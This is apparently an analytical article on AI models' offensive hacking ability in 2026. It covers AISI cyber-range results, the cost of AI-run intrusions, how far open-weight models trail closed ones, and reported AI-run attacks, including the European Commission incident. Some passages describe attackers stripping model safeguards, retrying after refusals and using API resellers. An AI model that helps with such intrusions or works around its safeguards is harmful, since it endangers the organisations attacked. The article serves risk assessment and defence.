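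The Last Ones was an easy target. It had no defensive software, nobody trying to stop the intruder, and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

### A network with no planted route

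AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators have a dedicated computer for their most sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines. AISI did not deliberately build in a route for attackers to get through the network.

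The models started on an attack machine connected to the network, but they had no login details for the network. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the research section by obtaining a scrambled copy of its chief administrator's password. AISI gave them this goal but no advice on how to reach it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed; an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

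| Range | Results published in 2026 | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April | Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

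GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours. News reports such as Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) led with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Some reports compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares taking a test with building one. A fair comparison would need a human completion time for Zero Energy, which AISI has not published.

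These times can't be compared with CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes either, because timing on Zero Energy continued until the model controlled the whole research section.

The models' methods also surprised AISI. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services and designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, where a model could get through by finding the route the designers had left.

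GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of a model that is strong at some of the three abilities and weak at others. In July it had the best result of any model on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it found and exploited serious zero-days in several real systems, including mobile operating systems and databases. In the same tests, it was weak against hardened targets and at orchestration (coordinating the parts of a long operation). On Zero Energy, it could not put together a complete attack.

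That failure is limited evidence of what a determined attacker could do with the model, since AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Such choices mattered a lot when the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network. At first only Claude Mythos finished. Then a cheap *harness*, the software that runs a model and gives it tools, closed the gap between Mythos and other models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*.

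The successes have a different weakness as evidence. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra twelve times on the same network, Zero Energy. This shows that the model is reliable on that network but not how many others it could take over, and any quirk of Zero Energy could have helped it in every run.

### What Zero Energy left out

AISI introduced at least one such quirk by misconfiguring the router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no passwords, but in effect they began with an unintended foothold. Zero Energy therefore measured what a model can do after a break-in better than whether it can break in. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

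AI models can get into some real systems without new exploits. Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents can't substitute for the missing first stage of the Zero Energy test, because a carefully secured company should have fewer exposed passwords.

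The models also faced only automatic protective software, with no person or AI system investigating alerts or removing the intruder. This matters because avoiding detection seems to be the skill that has improved least. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion, compared with Sol's 51%.

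A median of 15.4 hours would give a good security team plenty of time to notice the attack. Coinbase detected and blocked the 2019 attack within hours. Other companies are much slower, and Hutchins writes in MalwareTech that it can take days to go from an alert to a completed repair. The test had no defenders, but that may make less difference when applying its results to these slower companies.

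Two technical choices made the network easier to attack. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps login secrets in a separate protected area, because it did not work well with the virtual machines the range ran on. AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November on systems that lacked the security updates released since September.

The effect of the network's size is harder to judge. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks, and it had no cloud services, no real employees and none of the old equipment that companies tend to forget about. A larger network would have given the models more to search, but also more mistakes to find. Employees can fall for a trick or leave a password in a file, so simulated machines without users offer fewer openings.

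AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public can get them to do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who gets one request past the safeguards would still need the model to keep helping throughout a 15-hour attack. The safeguards would not protect against someone who obtained a similarly capable model without them.

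In AISI's view, its results support OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models, because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target from a general goal. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". These findings can both be right, because Zero Energy followed many good practices but was not fully hardened. It had an open path through its router, missing updates and Credential Guard turned off.

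### Hutchins's reading of the April result

Hutchins concluded from the April test on The Last Ones that Mythos was a weak attacker, because it failed 70% of the time on a deliberately vulnerable network that nobody was defending. He thought this should have reduced the excitement about AI intruders, and added that a criminal could hire several people for the price of one successful attempt. He acknowledged that the model averaged 22 steps and was still improving as AISI let it do more work on each attempt.

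His figures were old when he published them in September. He presented a 70% failure rate as a measure of the best offensive AI, but it was for a model from April. By September, the newer Mythos had finished The Last Ones in most of its attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol had since done better than a later Mythos model on the same range.

The December result answers almost all of this part of his argument. Two models succeeded in every completed run on a better-protected network with no planted route, at a small fraction of the price he had estimated. Some timings are also now available, which he had complained were missing from the April test.

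On Zero Energy, AISI saw the models develop new techniques when the known ones did not work. This counts against the Coinbase security chief's view that AI "just automates existing and well-documented attack techniques". For Mythos, though, his view was close to Anthropic's own description. Carlini and colleagues write that the model relied on well-understood methods, as most human attackers do.

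AISI's mistake gave the models an accidental foothold in Zero Energy, which made the test easier, but the result still counts against Hutchins's argument. He tells companies to assume that an attacker will get in at some point and to practise stopping one who is already inside, and he argues that the best defences are those within the network. The mistake turned Zero Energy into something close to the exercise he recommends, and the defences inside it failed every time against the two strongest models.

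But the range did not have all the defences he has in mind. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, his leading example of protection that an attacker can't beat by being fast. It works by moving secrets away from where the attacker looks for them. He also wants protective software to cut off a machine automatically at the first clear sign that someone is stealing passwords. The range had automated protection, but the published results do not show whether it would have done this. To test his advice properly, AISI would have to run the Astra models again with those defences in place.

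A simulation also cannot refute his main claim that most criminals do not use AI for this work. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh writes that the progress of frontier models changes the risks for every organisation. Both men could be right for a while if the models can do the work before many attackers have a reason to use them, or access to them.

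## What an AI attack costs, and how fast the price falls

Martin measures the cost of AI by the hardware needed to run a model. Hutchins measures it by the price of using one, and he arrives at a figure that few criminals would have reason to pay. They are using "cheap" in different senses, and there are three to distinguish.

The *hardware cost* is the cost of the computers needed to run a model. It matters most to attackers who want to run their own copy of an open-weight model. The *price of an attempt* is what the attacker pays to have a model try once. The *expected cost of a success* is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate, because the attacker also pays for the failures. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 needs about 3.3 attempts per success on average, so if each attempt costs $100, a success costs about $333.

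A model that is cheap to run may still fail to complete an attack. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model never finished The Last Ones, the simulated office network on which AISI tested Mythos, so nobody knows how many $1.19 attempts it would need to succeed, or whether it could succeed at all.

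The OpenBSD bug is another example. *you will be outspent on tokens*, a blog post by the security vendor Pensar, puts the cost of the run that found the bug at about $50. But nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed, and together they cost nearly $20,000.

### What Mythos cost in April

Hutchins calculated his price from two public numbers. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million *tokens* per attempt on The Last Ones. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge by the token. At Anthropic's price of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, an attempt using all 100 million would cost $2,500 if the model only read and $12,500 if it only wrote. Since Mythos succeeded 3 times in 10, MalwareTech puts the cost of a success at about $8,000 to $42,000. Hutchins says a criminal could easily hire several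 people for that amount.

Even the low end of his range is probably much too high. Opus costs a fifth as much per token as Mythos Preview, so by his method an Opus run would cost $500 to $2,500, but AISI's figure was $85. The difference is probably because an agent resends the growing record of its work to the model at every step, and developers steeply discount text that the model has just processed.

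The blog post *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (2026) multiplies AISI's $85 by five to allow for the higher price of Mythos, which gives $425 per attempt. Each success would then cost about $1,400 if 3 attempts in 10 succeed, or about $700 at the 6 in 10 that a newer version reached in May.

Another blog post, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026), gives an in-between estimate of $880 per attempt and $2,900 to $3,500 per success, allowing for Mythos using more tokens on the later, harder steps. It compares this with a human expert who finishes the range in 14 hours, which would cost about $1,750 to $2,625 at British rates of $125 to $190 an hour. AISI has also published an estimate of 20 hours, which would raise the human cost to between $2,500 and $3,800.

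So in April, a Mythos break-in and a hired expert cost roughly the same, given the uncertainty in these numbers. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At $425 per attempt, that range puts the cost of a success between $650 and $6,400. Consultants' fees may also differ from what a criminal pays an accomplice. Hutchins was right that the model had no clear price advantage over people, but his figures made it look far more expensive than it was.

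AI already had a clear advantage on single tasks. In the same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a problem that involved reverse-engineering an unfamiliar program in under 11 minutes, for $1.73, while an expert had needed about 12 hours.

### What Zero Energy cost in December

AISI's paper on Zero Energy, the harder range with no planted route, includes cost estimates for the runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's headline run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Constantin also gives median costs of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

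| Source of the price | Model and range | One attempt | Success rate | One success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareTech | Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | $2,500–12,500 | 3 of 10 | $8,000–42,000 |
| *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* | Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | $880 | 3 of 10 | $2,900–3,500 |
| AISI's price for Opus, times five | Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | $425 | 3 of 10 | $1,400 |
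| AISI's paper, in Constantin | GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | $429 (median) | 11 of 11 | About $429 |
| AISI's paper, in Constantin | GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | $168 (median) | 12 of 12 | About $168 |

The $50 is the cost of the best of twelve runs, while Hutchins's $42,000 is an average that includes the cost of failures, so the two figures don't show that the price of an attack fell more than 800-fold in eight months. The median of $168 is a fairer comparison, but the mean would be better still, because expected cost depends on it and a few long runs could pull it well above the median.

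The pricing method matters even more. The $168 figure is a 50-fold to 250-fold drop from Hutchins's range, but only about an eightfold drop from the $1,400 calculated from AISI's own prices. Most of the apparent drop comes from an overestimate in April.

An eightfold fall in under eight months is still fast, and it probably understates the change, because Zero Energy is the harder network. The fall also reflects several causes. The newer model comes from a different company, which charges different prices, and it succeeds more often and may need fewer steps. Separating the change over time from the difference between networks would require GPT-6.2 Astra's results on The Last Ones or Mythos Preview's on Zero Energy.

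A criminal could not simply have paid either price, because access to Mythos Preview was restricted and the public Astra models had safeguards. Both prices also exclude the cost of getting into the network.

Dividing the price of an attempt by the success rate also assumes that a failure has no consequences beyond its own price. If attempts are independent and the target never changes, a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and one that succeeds 1 time in 10 has a 65% chance, according to *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*. If people are monitoring the network, a failed attempt can set off an alarm, and they may then close the way in. The second try would be less likely to succeed than the first, and a success would cost more than the formula gives.

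A few prices come from outside the ranges. In July, AISI had a frontier model attack a test copy of its own research platform, and the model found a chain of five weaknesses for under £150 in tokens. An Anthropic researcher gave a small version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, the public details of a fix to the Chrome browser. The model produced a working exploit for $20.40 after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of the researcher's attention. Each price comes from a single successful session, so neither gives an expected cost.

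The price of an attack matters more when the victim is small. A criminal who hopes for a $20 million ransom has little reason to care whether an attack costs $168 or $1,400. But suppose that one attempt in a hundred against small victims ends with a payment of $10,000. Each attempt is then worth $100 on average, so it loses money at $168 and makes money at $50. Falling prices make it profitable to attack targets that were never worth a skilled person's time. This fits Martin's prediction that attacks will become "more frequent" better than it fits his opening story about an elite group and a large exchange.

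### From $10 million to $100,000

Martin predicts that a model that needs $10 million of hardware today could need closer to $100,000 worth "a year or two from now", a hundredfold drop. The best evidence on how fast prices are falling covers the price of using models, not of owning the hardware.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At this rate, a cost of $10 million would fall to about $770,000 after one year, $100,000 after 1.8 years and $59,000 after two. The trend is consistent with the later end of Martin's range. For his forecast to come true within one year, prices would have to fall 100-fold in that time instead of the usual 13-fold.

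Other measurements show slower and more varied declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall between 5-fold and 10-fold a year, so a hundredfold drop would take two to three years. It also cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. Martin's hundredfold fall would take under a year and a half at the first rate and almost four years at the second. Declines in individual cases can be faster. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, quotes Epoch's example of a science test on which the price of a 75% score fell about 725-fold in under 18 months, compared with the 47-fold fall that the average trend would have produced.

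None of those benchmarks tests hacking, but AISI's July prices allow a rough check because they cover tasks that an older closed model and a newer open-weight one both solved every time. Opus 4.6, released in February, cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, released in June, cost $6.12. That is a 2.5-fold fall in four months, or about 15-fold a year, close to Epoch's average. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. That 45-fold fall in five months can hardly be a trend, because it reflects how little DeepSeek charges.

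The price of an answer is also an imperfect guide to the price of the computer that produces it. A developer's charge includes its profit and spreads the cost of each computer over many customers at once. Many large models use only a small part of themselves for each word, which makes each answer cheap, but the computer must still hold the whole model in memory. The price of using such a model can therefore fall a lot even if the computer needed to run it gets no cheaper.

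Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, write that the price of reaching a benchmark score is falling six times faster than the price of computing power. If it fell only as fast as the price of computing power, a hundredfold drop would take nearly 11 years instead of 1.8. Martin's forecast therefore depends mainly on developers fitting the same ability into smaller models. He mentions this, writing that researchers are looking for ways to run larger models on less hardware.

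Something like it happened within months. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In August, another Chinese company, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), announced GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, although it is about a ninth the size of Kimi K3. At one byte per parameter, a common way to store them, Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory plus some working space, or at least 35 of Nvidia's widely used 80-gigabyte H100 chips. GLM-5.3 needs 320 gigabytes plus working space, which fits on one server with eight H100s.

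A single server of that kind costs a few hundred thousand dollars, which is much closer to Martin's $100,000 than to his $10 million. He did not explain the $10 million, so it is hard to say how far the price has fallen. That figure may cover the equipment a company needs to serve many customers, while an attacker needs only enough for one user.

Attackers can also rent the server instead of buying it. A team that removed GLM-5.3's safeguards used about 2,200 hours of chip time for roughly $4,400, or $2 an hour. At that rate, eight chips for 15 hours cost $240. The hardware cost still matters to a group that wants to leave no trace with any rental company, but for others the barrier Martin describes was low by the autumn.

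### How far open-weight models trail

AISI measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by comparing the release dates of models that perform about equally well. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released about four months before it. On the ranges, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concluded in July that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges.

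A model only months behind the frontier can be much less capable if the frontier has just jumped. GLM-5.2 matched models from before Mythos, and AISI warned that its result did not predict when open-weight models would repeat the jump to Mythos. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, described the gap more favourably, saying that GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out half a year earlier, according to Aspen Digital.

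In a joint test published on 23 July, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could also finish The Last Ones, though only once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while Mythos Preview had averaged 22 in April and the best American models now averaged 28.5. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and CAISI placed the model about four months behind the American frontier.

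Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on a public benchmark, and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. Anthropic sells a rival product and has an interest in making open-weight models look dangerous, but it also conceded that a free model had nearly caught up with its most famous one.

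By then, a newer version of Mythos, Mythos 5, was out. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own results, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding flaws, about level with Mythos 5's 83.8%. At exploiting flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. The free models have caught up at finding flaws, the ability Martin's OpenBSD example illustrates, but are catching up more slowly at exploiting them, which an attacker needs to do next.

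### Small models and the FreeBSD flaw

These gaps would matter much less if a model small enough to run on a laptop could do what Mythos did. *The AI cybersecurity cost equation that the Anthropic Mythos debate is missing*, a Compare the Cloud article, reports that eight cheaper models found the same FreeBSD flaw as Mythos, and it calls the results identical. One of those models has only 3.6 billion parameters and costs 11 cents per million tokens, less than a thousandth of Mythos Preview's price for output tokens.

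The results are identical only in that each model pointed to the same flaw. Mythos also wrote an exploit that gave an outsider control of the server. Finding a flaw is also a smaller achievement when someone has already narrowed the search, because recognising an error in a short piece of code is far easier than picking that piece out of a whole operating system. A weak model that flags most of the code it reads will flag the same bug, along with thousands of imaginary ones that a person must then rule out. To match Mythos, a small model would have to search the same code from the start and produce a list of suspected flaws short enough to be worth checking.

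Still, the result is some reason to doubt that finding flaws needs the most expensive model. A patient attacker could run a small model over a lot of code for very little money and pass only the promising results to a better one. Mark Beare of the security company Malwarebytes argues in the same article that cost naturally limits AI hacking. That limit is weakest for searches like this, where the work divides into many small pieces.

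Small models have also been catching up with frontier models in general ability. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. It used tests of knowledge, reasoning and users' preferences, and a model can do well on those without being able to sustain a 15-hour intrusion.

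### What Moonshot took out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Although open-weight developers can't watch their users, they can decide what a model learns. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33% on the same test.

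The removal doubled the model's failure rate on that test, from 9.5% to 19%. But if the score is treated as the chance that an attempt succeeds, an attacker now needs an average of 1.23 attempts per success instead of 1.10, which raises the expected cost of a success by only 12%. Moonshot undid about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model.

The reason may be that most of the skill did not come from hacking material. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, for which Moonshot used far more computing power across hundreds of kinds of task. Z.ai likewise said that GLM-5.3's hacking ability emerged during this later stage. A model that becomes very good at reading code, running programs and correcting its own mistakes has learned much of what an intruder does, even if no one showed it an attack.

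Filtering the training data has one advantage over teaching a model to refuse. Someone who has the weights can remove a refusal and recover the skill beneath it, but if the model never learned the skill, they have to teach it. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Once they are available, anyone with suitable material and enough computing power can try to teach the model the missing skill, though this is expensive because the model is as large as Kimi K3.

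### Restricted release as a head start

Martin calls defenders' early access to models like Mythos "a real benefit" but "a temporary one". Less than five months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. In that time, according to Fasano and colleagues, the selected organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

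How much this helped depends on whether the flaws were fixed. GLM-5.3 could still find a flaw that a defender had found in May if nobody had fixed it by September. At the time of the announcement, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found. The useful head start is therefore the open-weight models' lag minus the time it takes to write a fix and get customers to install it. If that takes three months, a four-month lag leaves one month to find the flaws.

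Some critics thought the head start was over by June. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that free models had already closed the gap. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* added that the policy had backfired because it kept most defenders away from the best model while attackers could download one nearly as good. It predicted that people would host such models for others and sell access on a black market.

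The critics were early on the timing. GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of The Last Ones on average, and AISI rated it no better than Opus 4.5 on that range. In June, defenders with Mythos still had capabilities that attackers could not download. The complaint about who got access is harder to answer. A fix to Firefox or Linux protects everyone who installs it, whoever found the flaw. But a company outside the programme, as Coinbase was in April while it waited for access, could not use Mythos on its own private systems, where Martin says defenders have their greatest advantage.

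Safeguards did little to extend the head start. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. An experienced team could remove them for an estimated $1,200, and several developers put versions without them online within days of the release. Even so, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model by 6 October. This is weak reassurance, because an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with the developer.

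OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If AISI's lag of four to seven months still holds, an open-weight model of similar hacking ability will appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. That estimate might be too early, since the lag is based on models older than Mythos, and other developers may follow Moonshot and withhold some of that ability. But the earliest date in Martin's "year or two" is the end of May 2027, and by then attackers may be able to download a model much stronger than the one he was worried about.

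## How attackers have used AI so far

Hackers use cheap AI to break into computer systems. By the beginning of December 2026, government agencies in Britain and the United States had reported such attacks from incidents they had handled themselves. When Philip Martin published his article in May, there was much less evidence, and most of it came from AI developers and other companies. It is harder to establish how common these attacks have become, partly because people use "AI attacks" to mean very different things.

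### AI-assisted and AI-run attacks

In an *AI-assisted* attack, a person decides each step and uses a model for tasks such as writing an email or a piece of code. In an *AI-run* attack, an AI agent chooses the steps and carries them out, though a person may still pick the target and check on progress.

Philip Martin's forecast of attacks carried out in hours depends mostly on attacks run by AI. A criminal who uses a model only to draft emails still has to work through each network himself, so his own speed limits the attack. If he leaves that work to an agent, he can attack many organisations at once, even while he sleeps.

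Victims often can't tell which kind of attack they suffered, because the stolen files are the same either way. The best evidence is the record of the exchange between the attacker and the model. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can see which decisions the attacker made and which the model made. Investigators sometimes find similar records among an attacker's own files. Without either, they have to rely on the traffic on the victim's network. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists faster decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered credentials as general signs of an agent at work.

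Speed alone is weak evidence of an AI agent, since the worms that Hutchins describes were faster than any language model. But a simple script mostly repeats what its author wrote, and a person who hits an obstacle needs time to think of another approach. An intruder that keeps finding sensible new approaches within seconds is probably an agent. Even then, the traffic doesn't show who chose the victim or decided what to steal.

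This evidence is getting harder to collect as attackers turn to open-weight models, which they can run privately.

### Cases before May 2026

The two best-known cases of 2025 came from Anthropic's records of how people had used Claude Code, its coding agent. In August, the company reported that a criminal had used the agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. He then threatened to publish the data, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The model helped him get into networks, selected which data to take and drafted the ransom demands. Anthropic did not quantify the model's share of the work.

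In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had directed Claude Code at about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. It estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

A share like that measures how much of the work the model did, but not how important each task was. Choosing the target, for example, is a single decision, but the whole campaign depends on it. The model also made mistakes that a person had to catch, such as reporting login details that did not work and presenting public information as secret. Only Anthropic had the full records, so outsiders could not check the estimate.

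In the third case, Amazon's security team reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills had broken into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The evidence included the attacker's own files, which he had left on a publicly accessible server, among them attack plans and tools that AI had written. He got in through weak passwords on login pages exposed to the internet, not through software flaws in the firewalls. When he met a well-protected network, he usually moved on to an easier one. By Amazon's description, this was mainly an AI-assisted attack, but its scale would once have required a team.

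Philip Martin could have used any of these cases as the example his article lacks. PromptLock would have been a bad choice because, according to MalwareTech, it was a university research project that nobody had ever used in a real attack. Security vendors and technology news sites had spent weeks discussing what they took to be the first AI-powered ransomware.

### The change in the autumn of 2026

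In early September, Hutchins wrote that AI-automated attacks were "still extremely rare". He has spent over a decade as an analyst studying criminals' servers and source code. He said the attacks might seem more frequent to other people because any attack that involves AI makes headlines, while ordinary phishing is too common to be news. He also thought criminals had little reason to build things with AI, because they could already rent malware, phishing services and access to company networks from other criminals. In his view these services were cheaper and worked better.

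By then, however, criminals no longer had to build their own tools. In July a developer had released ARTEX, a free program that uses commercial AI models to find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Alexander Martin, 2026). ARTEX is one of several *agentic offensive frameworks*, which let an AI model run hacking tools in sequence by itself. Their developers generally intended them for authorised security tests. Hutchins had argued that criminals use whatever is cheap, easy and good enough, and a ready-made framework that anyone could download fitted that description.

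Criminals had started using AI in attacks before Hutchins published. According to an FBI alert of 13 November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), malicious use of ARTEX had begun by August. The campaign that Ezra and Zhang describe began on 31 August and reached its first victim in under four hours. Hutchins may still have been right that such attacks were rare, but they were less hypothetical than he made them sound.

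The NCSC took longer to report a change. On 22 September, Alexander Martin noted that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks. Martin also reported that the agency's 3 November annual review still described no matching rise in exploitation, although the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Then, on 24 November, a post by three NCSC officials, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

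The two November statements seem to conflict, because according to the second, the rise had already lasted about two months when the first appeared. But they may describe different things. The annual review compared all exploitation with the large number of newly discovered flaws, while the later post was about attacks that involve AI. If attackers used AI for break-ins they would otherwise have done by hand, the number of AI attacks would rise without increasing the total. Investigators also need time to work out which tool an intruder used, so the agency may not have recorded some of the October attacks as AI attacks until November.

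The NCSC calls these attacks "AI-assisted", but many seem closer to AI-run. According to Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency blames the frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Software sends requests to a model through an API. These resellers sell API access without the developer's permission, so their customers can use a commercial model even if its developer would have turned them away.

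Organisations in several sectors reported automated attempts on all their internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the intruder a foothold from which an agent or a person could continue, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*. Weaker models are useful to attackers who only need a foothold. In AISI's July test, DeepSeek V4-Pro never took over the whole of a simulated company network, but a criminal who only wants a way in doesn't need it to, because he can do the rest himself or sell the access.

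CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui told a conference in November about an AI-run break-in at a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it which systems to examine or how to look. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a well-known type of flaw, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Loui said CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Many use older models whose safeguards are easy to get around. If the model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and try again.

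### The attack on the European Commission

The European Commission detected a cyberattack on 22 October and confirmed it on 19 November, after the news site Politico reported it. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said "this was done with AI tools" (The Brussels Times, *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*, 2026). He did not name the tool, but an EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified it as ARTEX.

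The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. But the intruder may not have caused all of that directly. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) reports Regnier's statement that the Commission itself took several applications offline "as a protective and preventive measure" and had since restored most of them. The Commission notified the individuals affected, but it found no evidence of a general breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

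The October attack was the first AI-assisted attack that the EU had reported, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). It was the third cyber incident the Commission had disclosed that year, after a breach through Ivanti software in January and a breach of its cloud systems in March. Officials have not linked the three. The first two breaches involved no reported help from AI, and nothing published so far shows that the October attack needed it.

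Regnier's phrase "AI-generated cyber campaign" also does not make clear how much of the attack the AI carried out. ARTEX can run much of an attack by itself, but a person can also use it only to search for openings. The Commission has not disclosed which of these happened or how long the attack took.

### American and Japanese evidence

American agencies have reported more attacks but given little detail about most of them. On 1 December, CISA stated in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks, which affected federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reported that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected.

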